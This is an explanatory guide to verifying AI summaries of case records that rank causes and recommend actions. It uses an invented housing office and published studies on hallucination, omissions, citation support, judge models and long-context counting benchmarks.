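# Checking AI summaries of case records that rank causes and recommend actions

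## What an AI summary of case records claims

An AI summary of case records is a text that a language model writes from files such as applications, complaints, interview transcripts or consultation responses. Public bodies and other offices use these summaries to save reading time. Many summaries also name the main reason for a problem and recommend a remedy, and staff may then act on both. To check a summary, somebody has to compare it with its source records, which are the files it should describe.

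Take an invented housing office. It has closed 2,000 applications, and it decided 400 of them late. A manager gives all 2,000 files to a language model and asks why decisions run late. The model writes:

> Missing documents are the leading cause of late decisions, followed by caseworker handovers. The office should require complete documents at intake.

A handover happens when one caseworker passes an unfinished application to another, and intake is when the office accepts an application. The summary's two sentences contain several kinds of claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others. The advice sounds reasonable, though, and the manager could issue the instruction that same afternoon.

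### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Where it sits in the housing summary | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Implied: particular applications lacked documents and ran late | The file for each of those applications shows the missing document and the late decision |
| Ranking | "leading", "followed by" | Among the 400 late applications, more had missing documents than any other problem, and handovers came second |
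| Cause | "cause of late decisions" | Complete documents would have prevented more of the late decisions than the removal of any other problem |
| Recommendation | "should require complete documents at intake" | The rule would reduce late decisions, at a cost that the office and its applicants can accept |
| Certainty | "are", with no "probably" or "in most files" | Statements with wording this flat prove right almost every time |

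A claim is supported (some writers say "grounded") if a reader could derive it from the source records alone. The individual facts and the ranking can fully meet this standard. The causal claim can meet it only partly, and only if someone also checks the 1,600 applications that the office decided on time, because documents may have gone missing just as often in those. The recommendation cannot meet it, because closed applications don't show how people would have behaved under a rule that did not yet exist.

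The housing summary depends on hundreds of cases but mentions none individually. A longer version would probably cite one, for instance that application 1173 waited 24 days for proof of income. That is a single statement, which one record or a few can confirm or refute. The ranking is an aggregate statement, a claim about the whole set, so no individual file can refute it. A manager who opens ten late applications and finds missing documents in four has confirmed four single facts but still cannot tell which problem is more common across all 400.

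The summary conveys certainty through the wording of its other claims rather than in a separate sentence. "Missing documents appear in many late files and may contribute to delay" would draw on the same records but commit the office to much less.

### One case or many

The invented summary covers 2,000 cases, but several of the public uses under way in Britain in 2026 cover one case at a time. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, from the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, reports that all asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, have had a tool since April that summarises an applicant's interview transcript. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from work with children or vulnerable adults, attaches an AI summary to each safeguarding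 referral that arrives through its online portal. Police forces could use language models for summaries that support charging decisions, according to *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a brief from PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice.

Consultation analysis is the main example of the other type. When a ministry asks the public about a proposal, it may receive thousands of free-text answers, and officials want to know which themes recur and how often. The Department for Transport runs around 55 consultations a year and has built an analysis tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. Another government team is testing a tool called Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes the order of the themes as "the key driver of policy recommendations".

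The number of cases changes what a checker can do. An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), but a caseworker can still read it and compare it with the summary. Nobody in the housing office has read all 2,000 files, which is why the manager used a model. An office can also combine the two types by summarising each file separately and then asking a model to summarise the summaries. The model then can't use any detail that the first summaries left out.

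### How a language model produces a summary

A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To get a summary, an office supplies the records and an instruction as one long input. The model then produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on the input and the words already produced. The summary is new text, not sentences selected from the files. Open Rights Group argue that the asylum tools can therefore filter, reframe or omit facts that bear on a decision.

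This procedure doesn't require a tally. The phrase "leading cause" is common in management reports, and a model can produce it even if the files were never counted. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. If 2,000 files exceed that limit, the surrounding software has to split them into batches or select passages that look relevant, and the model may never receive the rest. Models in 2026 accept far more text than those of two years earlier, but the manager still needs to find out whether all 2,000 files went in.

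The housing summary is a single-pass summary, meaning the model wrote it after reading many records at once, without storing a label for each one. The alternative is label-then-count, which would work as follows in the housing office.

1. Staff, or the model, draw up a list of categories, here the possible reasons for delay: missing documents, handovers, a wait for a property inspection and so on.
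2. The model takes one application at a time and assigns it to every category that fits, preferably with a quotation from the file.
3. Ordinary software adds up the labels.

The office ends up with a table containing one row per application. Anyone who doubts the word "leading" can recount the rows, open the file behind any of them and disagree with the label. A single-pass summary provides no such table. The Department for Transport defines thematic analysis similarly, as extracting themes and then classifying individual responses by theme. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the science ministry's public record of the tool of that name, the tool also generates topics, merges duplicates and classifies each response. Many current models can write and run code, so a model may carry out all three steps itself if the manager asks. The manager needs to establish whether the model has left a label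 for each record that a person can inspect.

A summary based on labels still depends on human judgement. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, compared ways of analysing 63 United Nations documents on AI. In one method, a script sent each document separately to a model with fixed instructions. The model returned 473 codes, which are short labels for passages, with quotations. Because it handled each document separately, the raw output contained 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine in two further passes. They wrote the merging rules themselves and acknowledge that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". Similarly, if housing office staff split "missing documents" into documents that applicants never sent and documents that the office mislaid,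 handovers could move into first place without a change in any file.

A chat tool can also produce labels that a person can trace to their source. In the same study, a customised version of ChatGPT, working from a written protocol, produced 713 codes across the 63 documents, each with a quotation that the researchers could check. But it followed instructions inconsistently, sometimes produced spurious output, and needed manual validation throughout. A statistical topic model, which looks for clusters of words that occur together, cost very little and gave 14 rough topics with no quotations. Leam consider it useful at best for navigating a large collection.

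### Precision and recall

An office can measure how good the labels are. Suppose a caseworker reads 20 of the late applications in full and finds that 10 had missing documents. The model had labeled 8 of the 20 as missing documents, and the caseworker agrees with 6 of those 8.

If 10 records belong in a category and a model assigns 8 records to it, 6 of them correctly, its precision is 75%, the share of the assigned records that belong there (6 out of 8). Its recall is 60%, the share of the records belonging there that it assigned (6 out of 10). The 2 records wrongly included lower the precision, and the 4 left out lower the recall.

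The two figures together determine how far a count is off:

count from labels = true count × recall ÷ precision

Here the model's count is 10 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 8, a fifth below the true count of 10. If handovers had a true count of 9 and the model counted them correctly, the summary would wrongly rank them above missing documents.

Errors can also cancel out. If the model had assigned 10 applications to the category, with the same 6 correct, precision and recall would both be 60% and the count would be right. That may be good enough for a ranking, but not for a list of applicants to contact, because the list would include 4 people with no missing documents and omit 4 who had them.

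### Invented content and omissions

Invented content, usually called hallucination in technical writing, is anything in a summary with no basis in the source records. If the housing summary mentioned "the office's 28-day target" and no file contained such a target, that phrase would be invented content, even if it sounded plausible.

An omission is a fact in the records that matters to the decision but is missing from the summary. Suppose notes in 90 of the late files with missing documents show that the applicant had sent everything and the office lost it. The summary's statement about missing documents would still match the files, but its recommendation would place a new demand on applicants because of the office's own mistake.

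Whether a gap in a summary counts as an omission depends on what the summary is used for. Missing handover dates matter if a manager is planning staff rotas, but hardly at all if the manager is redesigning the application form.

A summary can also misinterpret what is in the file, a risk that PROBabLE Futures list alongside omissions and erroneous outputs. For example, a file might show that the office asked for a payslip on a Monday and received it that Wednesday, while the summary blames the payslip for a six-week delay. The payslip and the delay are both real, but the file doesn't show that one caused the other.

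A checker can look for invented content by taking each sentence in the summary and searching the records for its source. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the records and work out what the summary should have included, which is impossible with the summary alone. Illingworth points out that a summary from the safeguarding tool could miss an entire page of a referral and still pass the automated checks for unsupported content, with citations that open correctly.

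Some early measurements suggest that AI summaries lose details more often in some kinds of case than in others. *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts*, a results file still under revision, covers how reliably models keep risk-relevant details when they summarise sentencing remarks and offending histories. In one comparison, accuracy was 93% for shoplifting cases and 84% for terrorism cases. An office that tested its tool only on routine files could therefore overestimate how well the tool handles serious ones.

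### Matching the records and being right

People often ask whether a summary is "accurate" when they could mean any of three things.

**Does the summary match the records?** Anyone with the files and enough time can check this by comparing the texts. Support, as defined above, concerns only this question.

The case records themselves may be wrong. Caseworkers who close a late application may have to choose a reason from a menu, and "missing documents" is convenient because it blames the applicant for the delay. A summary could reproduce those entries perfectly and repeat the error 400 times. To check the entries, the office would have to look at dated receipts or email logs, or ask the applicants. An AI tool may also have produced the record. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation,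 interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about AI transcription and found that their views varied widely on how accurate it was and who should oversee it.

**Is the conclusion true of the world?** Missing documents might not be what makes decisions late, even if every file is correct and the summary matches them all. Applications that lack documents may be the complicated ones, which would have taken longer anyway.

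A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A model could invent its figure for handovers in an office where handovers really are the main problem, and its conclusion would be true but unsupported by the records. Similarly, a safeguard can make the records more accurate without making the summary match them. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that asylum applicants may correct the record of their interview but do not get to see the summary that the decision-maker reads.

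Of the three, the match with the records takes the housing manager the least work to test, because the files are already in the building. It is easiest to test on single statements.

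## Checking single statements against the records

Suppose the housing manager asks for a summary of one late application, number 1173, and has to decide which sentences in the summary to rely on. The file is short enough for the manager to read and compare with the summary. But first the manager needs a more exact test of support than whether a reader could derive a sentence from the file.

### The standard of support

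Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a test for whether a source supports a statement in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is a specific part of the records. For application 1173, s might be "the office received proof of income 24 days after asking for it", and P would be the dated entries for the request and the receipt.

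Each statement has to make sense on its own. "It arrived late" fails until someone replaces "it" with the name of a document. The statement also needs a date, because "the application is still open" can be true on Monday and false on Friday. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whether a text was clear before showing them the source, since people who have seen the source tend to supply missing information themselves. The raters then had to confirm that every part of the text followed from the source. A text failed if its wording was misleading, context was missing or a detail was slightly altered.

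P can support a statement without containing it word for word. In the paper's main example, a source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of an album, so a reader can work out that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Working out the time between two dates in a housing file is the same kind of step.

A statement can fail because the records conflict with it (contradicted) or because they neither support nor conflict with it (not found). The reviewers' comments in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* include examples of both. One AI summary described an examination as positive when the note recorded it as negative. Another listed follow-up appointments with two specialist departments that the note never mentioned. A contradicted statement needs correcting, but when a statement is not found, the manager first has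 to ask where it came from, because it may be invented or come from a document outside the file.

Studies differ in how they label statements that the records don't fully support. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tells its checking model to label a claim "not addressed" if the reference doesn't mention it, however plausible it sounds. It also treats certainty as part of the claim, so a claim that presents a possibility as a finding counts as contradicted. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) puts partly supported statements in the same class as contradicted ones. Error rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

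"Not found" also depends on where the checker looked. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the citations in AI answers to 100 Ukrainian legal queries against two reference collections. About 15–21% of the citations looked invented when checked against the sparser collection, and about 1% or fewer did when checked against the fuller one. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), reviewers had to distinguish documents the search had missed from information that was absent from the patient's record. Someone checking a summary of a housing case should note whether "not found" covers only the case file or also the shared inbox.

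### Three sentences from one file

Here is the invented file for application 1173.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Application arrives without proof of income. Decision due 14 April |
| 5 March | Office writes to the applicant for proof of income |
| 10 March | Office books the property inspection for 28 April, the first date with a free inspector. Decision to follow inspection |
| 29 March | Proof of income arrives |
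| 28 April | Inspector visits |
| 2 May | Office issues decision |

The model summarises it as follows:

> The office received proof of income 24 days after asking for it. It asked for the document twice and inspected the property on 18 April. The applicant had not enclosed proof of income, and the office decided the application 18 days late.

The check has four steps.

1. Split the summary into minimal claims, each with one piece of information.
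2. Find the passage in the file that bears on each claim.
3. Judge whether the passage implies the claim.
4. Record the verdict, the passage and, for a failed claim, how serious the error is.

| Claim | Passage | Verdict | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of income arrived 24 days after the request | 5 and 29 March | Supported | – |
| The office asked for it twice | 5 March shows one letter | Not found | Minor |
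| The inspection took place on 18 April | 28 April | Contradicted | Serious |
| The applicant had not enclosed proof of income | 3 March | Supported | – |
| The decision came 18 days late | 3 March (due date) and 2 May | Supported | – |
| Implied: the missing document made the decision late | 10 March | Contradicted | Serious |

The second request is "not found" rather than "contradicted" because a caseworker could have phoned without making a note. The wrong inspection date is serious because it hides a ten-day wait for an inspector and makes the caseworker look slow.

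The last sentence of the summary is the hardest to check because both halves are true, but together they lead a reader to conclude that the applicant's missing document caused the delay. According to the file, no inspector was free until two weeks after the decision was due, so the decision would have been late even if the proof of income had come with the application. A checker who only splits the sentence at "and" and checks each half will pass it. The checker can catch the problem by writing down what the whole sentence leads a reader to believe and checking that as a further claim, as in the last row of the table.

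Summaries of medical records sometimes state a false cause explicitly. Chung and colleagues show an AI summary stating that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". The patient had a breathing tube, but the nursing notes record that staff inserted it for a procedure. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". The dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show control.

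*FactReasoner* (2025) gives a model sensible rules for splitting text into claims. Each claim should contain one piece of information, use names instead of pronouns and add nothing to the original text. But methods still divide the same text differently. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. If each list contained two false claims, the same biography would score 90% with the first method and 94% with the second, so scores are comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

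Software can also turn a true sentence into a false claim when it splits the sentence up. One summary in Chung and colleagues' study listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, that together showed no sign of various conditions. The software produced the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. But sentences left whole are more often impossible to check. About a fifth of the sentences from doctors' own summaries were fragments, instructions or too vague to be true or false, compared with 0.4% of the claims that a model had rewritten from the same text.

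People checking summaries need a written scale to grade how serious an error is. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how well pairs of language models agreed when grading the importance of the same details from medical consultations. Agreement was 0.18 without a scale and 0.66 with one, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the second result came from a different pair of models and a different set of details. In the housing office, an error could count as serious if correcting it might change the decision on the application or what the office does about delays.

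How alarming an error rate is depends partly on how serious the errors are rated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences. They found invented content in only 1.47%, but rated 44% of those cases as serious enough to affect a patient's care.

### Why a citation is not yet support

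Many tools print a link to the record beside each sentence. The link makes it faster to find the passage, which is the second step of the check, but somebody still has to judge whether the passage implies the claim. A summary could cite application 1173 for "applicants often ignore the first letter", and the link would open a real file that doesn't support the claim.

Models now rarely cite things that don't exist, so checking for dead links catches few bad citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal norms by 15 models. Of these, 1.6% pointed to a norm that did not exist, while 45.2% pointed to a real norm that didn't support the claim. The best model cited correctly 90.3% of the time and the worst 23.1%. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), where models answered biomedical research questions, one judge model estimated that 15.9% of the real citations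 led to a paper that didn't support the claim, and a second judge model estimated 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the rest of the paper.

A model can also cite the right passage but misdescribe its role. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model extract the citations from 50 court judgments and explain what the judge used each one for. Human annotators accepted about 80% of those explanations.

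Quotations are easier to check than links, because the reader sees the evidence without opening the file. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four medical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation was genuine, and a judge model assessed whether it supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best models reached 72–78% full support.

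Most of the shortfall came from details missing from the quotations. For example, one claim advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation covered only the aspirin. When Zhang and colleagues searched the rest of the guideline sections given to Claude Opus 5, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had usually made a claim that the source supported but quoted too little of the source. A checker who finds only half a claim in the quotation should therefore search the rest of the file before recording "not found".

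Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, found that the sources cited by GPT-4 with web search did not support about 30% of its statements.

### How automatic checkers work

An entailment model is a small language model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the first implies the second, conflicts with it or does neither. To check a summary, software pairs the record with each sentence of the summary and uses the model to estimate the probability of each outcome. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied this method to 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials. A sentence passed if the probability that the trial record implied it exceeded 0.5, and each summary's score was the share of its sentences that passed. Earlier examples of the approach include SummaC (2022), which worked sentence by sentence because entailment models had been trained on short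 texts, and MiniCheck (2024), a small model built to check claims against documents.

The main alternative is to use a general language model as a judge. The software sends the model the claim, the relevant passages and definitions of the verdicts, and the model returns a verdict, often with a reason. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), model judges agree closely with people but add a cost for every query.

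VeriFact, the most thorough test on case records, splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes and passes them to a judge model. Chung and colleagues tried it on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries about 100 patients. Doctors wrote some of the summaries and a model wrote the others. Three clinicians labelled every statement, which took 1,618 hours in all.

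On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact at its best matched the clinicians' settled verdict for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of minimal claims. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. VeriFact's figures somewhat overstate how good the tool is, because most of the statements were supported and a checker that passed nearly everything would also have scored well. Both VeriFact and the clinicians were weak at telling "contradicted" from "not found". Where at least one clinician had marked a statement as not supported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. VeriFact used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, as its judge, and newer models may do better.

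Tests of other judge models give similar numbers on simpler material. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check short news summaries, and both matched the existing human labels 86–89% of the time. Some of the labels were wrong. Two of the researchers rechecked the labels that both models disagreed with, and sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other, although they could see the models' reasons while deciding. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge model disagreed with a human annotator on 10–14% of sentences, and the weakest on up to 28.6%.

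When most claims are supported, software with a 10% error rate can flag more supported claims than unsupported ones. Suppose the housing office checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, and the software misjudges one in ten of each kind. It flags 45 of the 50 unsupported claims, but also 95 of the 950 supported ones, so only about a third of its 140 flags are correct. Still, a person who checks those 140 claims will find nearly all the unsupported ones with far less work than checking all 1,000.

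### Why a checker can pass "the leading cause"

Given the sentence "Missing documents are the leading cause of late decisions" and all 2,000 housing files, a checker built like VeriFact would search for the passages most similar to the sentence. It would find 50 from late files with missing documents, because there are many such passages, and pass them to the judge model. Every passage would fit the sentence, and a lenient judge would return "supported".

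The search would have returned much the same 50 passages whether handovers delayed 50 applications or 250, because the query was about missing documents, not handovers. The verdict therefore doesn't show which problem delayed more applications. A strict judge would return "not found" because no passage contains a ranking, but it would do so even if the ranking were correct.

A ranking can meet the standard of support. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three films that run 178, 179 and 201 minutes, from which a reader can derive a total of 558. Only the three times together support that total. Similarly, the source for calling a cause "leading" has to be all 400 late files, and supporting the claim requires counting the causes recorded in them. A checker that works sentence by sentence should set aside any claim containing words such as "leading", "most" or "often" for a recount.

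### Searching from the record to the summary

None of these checks can find omissions. For example, the summary of application 1173 never mentions that the office had no free inspector until 28 April, and a checker would notice this only by looking for each file entry in the summary. *FactEHR* (2024) tests how well models split clinical notes into facts by checking each fact against the note and each sentence of the note against the list of facts.

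In medicine, reviewers report omissions more often than invented content. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected ten physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries of patient records. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at once, which probably explains some of the omissions. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of sentences, and the omission rate was 3.45%.

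Automatic judges are much worse at this task. Fox and colleagues, whose paper comes from a company that sells evaluation tools, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with a fact removed or with something added or altered. A judge model scored each version against the transcript, and the researchers measured how often the flawed copy scored lower than the accurate one. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50–0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. Telling the judge to look for missing information, or taking eight votes instead of one, barely helped. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so judges might do better with it on.

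Changing the procedure helped more. When the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods missed most of the flawed notes, and both did badly when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

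A list of every fact in a file would be long and mostly trivial, so the checker also needs to know which facts matter. *CARE* (2026) offers a workable definition for hospital records, in which a sentence is essential if removing it would make the story of the stay incomplete or misleading. If the same rule were adapted to housing records, the entry about the inspector would be essential.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) measured a sentence's importance by how likely doctors were to include it in their own summaries, using a model trained on 5,000 hospital admissions. For a new admission, the tool takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences from the notes and asks a language model which of them the AI summary fails to cover. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared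 with 3.32 for a method that had a language model judge importance. When both clinicians had to confirm an omission, the averages fell to 2.84 and 0.68. Nobody read the full records, so the number of omissions the tool missed is unknown.

A housing office with an archive of caseworkers' own summaries could use this approach, but the tool would also pick up the caseworkers' habits. If they rarely wrote down that the office had lost a document, the tool would learn to treat lost documents as unimportant. A written list of what every summary must include avoids this. For late applications, the list could be short: who held the file, what it was waiting for, and whether the applicant or the office was responsible for the wait.

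The office can't list every fact in 2,000 files, but it can take a sample of the late ones, note what a manager would need to know from each, and look for it in the summary. This would reveal files in which the office lost documents that the applicant had already sent. A checker that started from the summary's sentence about missing documents would have counted those files as support for it.

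## How a language model arrives at a ranking

The housing summary ranks missing documents first and caseworker handovers second. To judge whether that order reflects how often each cause occurs, the manager needs to find out whether the model counted anything.

### The steps of a valid ranking

To rank problems by frequency, a person or a machine has to follow the three steps of the label-then-count method and then sort the problems by count.

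1. Fix the categories. Someone lists the possible problems and writes down what belongs under each. The definition of "missing documents" has to settle, for example, whether a payslip that arrived one day late counts.
2. Decide on every record. With 400 late applications and seven categories, that makes 2,800 yes-or-no decisions.
3. Add up the yeses in each category.
4. Sort the totals.

The categories have to stay the same throughout. If a caseworker adds "inspection waits" to the list after 250 files, nobody has decided whether it applies to those files, so its total will probably be too low.

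A fixed list of categories also reduces the model's work. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) classify tasks by how many small decisions they need as a collection grows. Counting records in fixed categories takes one decision per record and a simple tally. If the topics aren't known in advance, the model has to compare each new record with every topic found so far. The researchers trained a small model separately on 22 tasks and lengthened the input from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Average scores fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the work grows in proportion to the number of records, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks where it grows faster, such as finding the passages on the rarest topic.

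### An ordered list without a count

A model can write an ordered list in a single-pass summary without taking any of these steps. The order may then depend more on how much text there is about a problem than on how many applications had it. A missing payslip leaves letters, reminders and a receipt in the file, while a handover may leave only a new name in the caseworker field, but each file is still only one application.

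Asking a model for numbers doesn't guarantee that it will count the records either. *From Weights to Words* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model a list of people's reasons for their choices and asks for the most frequent themes, each with a count and the ID numbers of the matching reasons. The model has to invent the themes, assign the reasons and add them up in one answer. The count it gives is generated text, like the rest of the answer. The ID numbers help because a checker can compare the length of each list with the stated count and open the listed records. Finding records that the model left off a list takes more work.

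Software often has to process long inputs in batches, and merging the results can change the ranking. Suppose it splits the 400 late files into four batches and keeps the two most frequent problems from each. Handovers appear in 25 files in every batch but always rank third, behind missing documents and another problem that differs from batch to batch. The merged list therefore omits handovers, even though they affected 100 files and could easily rank second overall.

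### When a search chooses the records

Some tools search for relevant files and give the model only those, so the ranking describes only the search results. Suppose the manager asks why decisions run late and the tool returns the 100 best matches. Files containing a letter that begins "We are sorry for the delay, we are still waiting for your…" match the question very well, but files that sat untouched for a month after a handover may not contain the word "delay". Even a perfect count of the 100 files returned could therefore rank the causes in the wrong order for all 400.

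*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 138 questions that required combining facts from 50 hotel descriptions. The model scored 31.52 out of 100 in a system that searched for passages and read them, and 71.74 in one that could filter and count the whole collection.

### How well models count by reading

The most useful test of counting by reading is the Oolong benchmark (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, *OOLONG*, 2025, since revised to include newer models). The researchers joined short, easily classified texts, such as text messages that are either spam or not, into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. They then asked, for instance, which label was most frequent, how many items had a given label, or whether a label became more common after a certain date. The model had to work out the labels itself. Most answers had to match exactly to score, but a numerical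 answer earned 0.75 of a point if it was off by one and about 0.56 if it was off by two.

Scores fell steeply as the input grew.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Bertsch and colleagues tested which step failed by giving four models the same inputs with the correct label written beside each item, so the models only had to find the relevant items and add them up. Scores rose by just 0.79 to 10.9 points, which suggests that the main difficulty was tallying, including picking out the items to tally. However, the researchers had chosen items that were easy to label and removed the few that two weaker models both got wrong. The reasons for delay in a housing file are harder to label than spam, so the office can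 expect labelling errors as well.

At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, often describing the task as impossible instead of answering. Of all the questions, GPT-5 got about 37% right and 46% wrong, while GPT-5.2 got about 17% right and 15% wrong. GPT-5.2 has the worse benchmark score, but a manager might prefer it because a refusal makes it clear that there is no count. The 400 late housing files would reach 256,000 tokens if they averaged 640 tokens each, roughly a page of text.

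Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions at that length, because it used up its token limit while reasoning.

A second part of Oolong is closer to real case files. It consists of transcripts of a role-playing show, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on single episodes and 36.5 on three episodes combined. When the researchers gave it a search tool instead of the full transcript, its scores on one and two episodes fell by 16 to 18 points.

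### Later models

Models released since then have improved, but they still can't count reliably by reading. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, generated new Oolong questions and gave GPT-5.4 the full text. Its score fell from 0.718 at 10,000 tokens to 0.479 at 320,000, where guessing would have earned 0.161. These figures are rough because there were only 30 questions at each length. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, tested GPT-5.6-sol by direct reading on 50 questions at 128,000 tokens. It scored 64%, about 18 points above GPT-5 in the original tests and roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro, although the questions were different.

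Other tests show a similar decline. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, did well on the easier long-input tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, found that Opus 4.6 without any tools scored below 20 on one Oolong dataset at the longest inputs, which ran to a million tokens. The newest models may do better, but an office would have to test them on its own kind of files.

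### Counting with code

A model that can write and run programs doesn't have to keep a tally while it reads. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a model uses code to work through a long text and can pass pieces of it to further model calls. On inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens, the system consistently beat GPT-5 reading the text directly.

The gain depends on what the program does with each record. It can search for text patterns, which takes less computation, or have a model read every record and store a label, which is more thorough. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) compared methods on 199 Oolong questions. GPT-5 scored 59.22% when it read the whole text directly and 71.75% as a coding agent that relied on text patterns. The score rose to 81.36% when the program sent the records to separate copies of the agent to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5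 reached 89.77% with the same method. GPT-5 still scored only 69.33% on questions with numerical answers, partly because Oolong deducts a quarter of the score for being off by one. An error that small would matter in the housing office only if two problems were nearly tied.

Running code on the file can also be cheaper than having the model read it directly. In tests by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol scored 70–86% with the four sets of tools they tried, against 64% by direct reading. The best result came from a simple setup that let the model run scripts on the file. That setup cost about 22 cents per question, compared with 69 cents for direct reading.

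Ehrlich and Blackman's tool, which they built into their own coding agent, closely follows the label-then-count method and also checks that each label has the required form. With Opus 4.6, it averaged 74.8 on Oolong, while Claude Code, a general coding agent, averaged 70.3 with the same model. The researchers discarded some questions because the model recognised the public test data and recalled the labels instead of working them out. Recall may have raised other published scores too, but it won't help with private housing files.

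Counting with code prevents arithmetic errors, but the program can still count the wrong thing. Suppose the model counts missing documents by searching for the word "outstanding". The program will include a file that says "no documents outstanding" and skip one that says "still waiting for payslip". It might report 163 applications every time it runs, and that precise number is easier to trust than "many", even though it may be no more accurate.

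Hasson and colleagues call this kind of precision "execution exactness". Their tool applies a filter to every document and counts the matches without error, but the model chooses the filter and may choose one that doesn't match the meaning of the question. To help with this, the tool shows the model sample text from the documents the filter included and those it left out. The tool still lost more than a quarter of the available marks on the hotel questions, and since its arithmetic was exact, badly chosen filters probably caused much of the loss. A competing system that first turned each hotel description into a row of a table scored 35.51. A table with one row per record can still give a wrong total if the entries or the columns are wrong.

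### Counts from wrong labels

Labels that look reasonable individually can still produce an inaccurate count. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) compared automatic and expert labels for 19 human values, such as security and achievement, in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The language model Gemma-2-9B, prompted with labelled examples, found 86% more mentions of values than the experts did. Adding a step that first decided whether a sentence expressed any value cut the excess to 61%. A version that the researchers had trained further on expert labels found 54% fewer mentions than the experts did.

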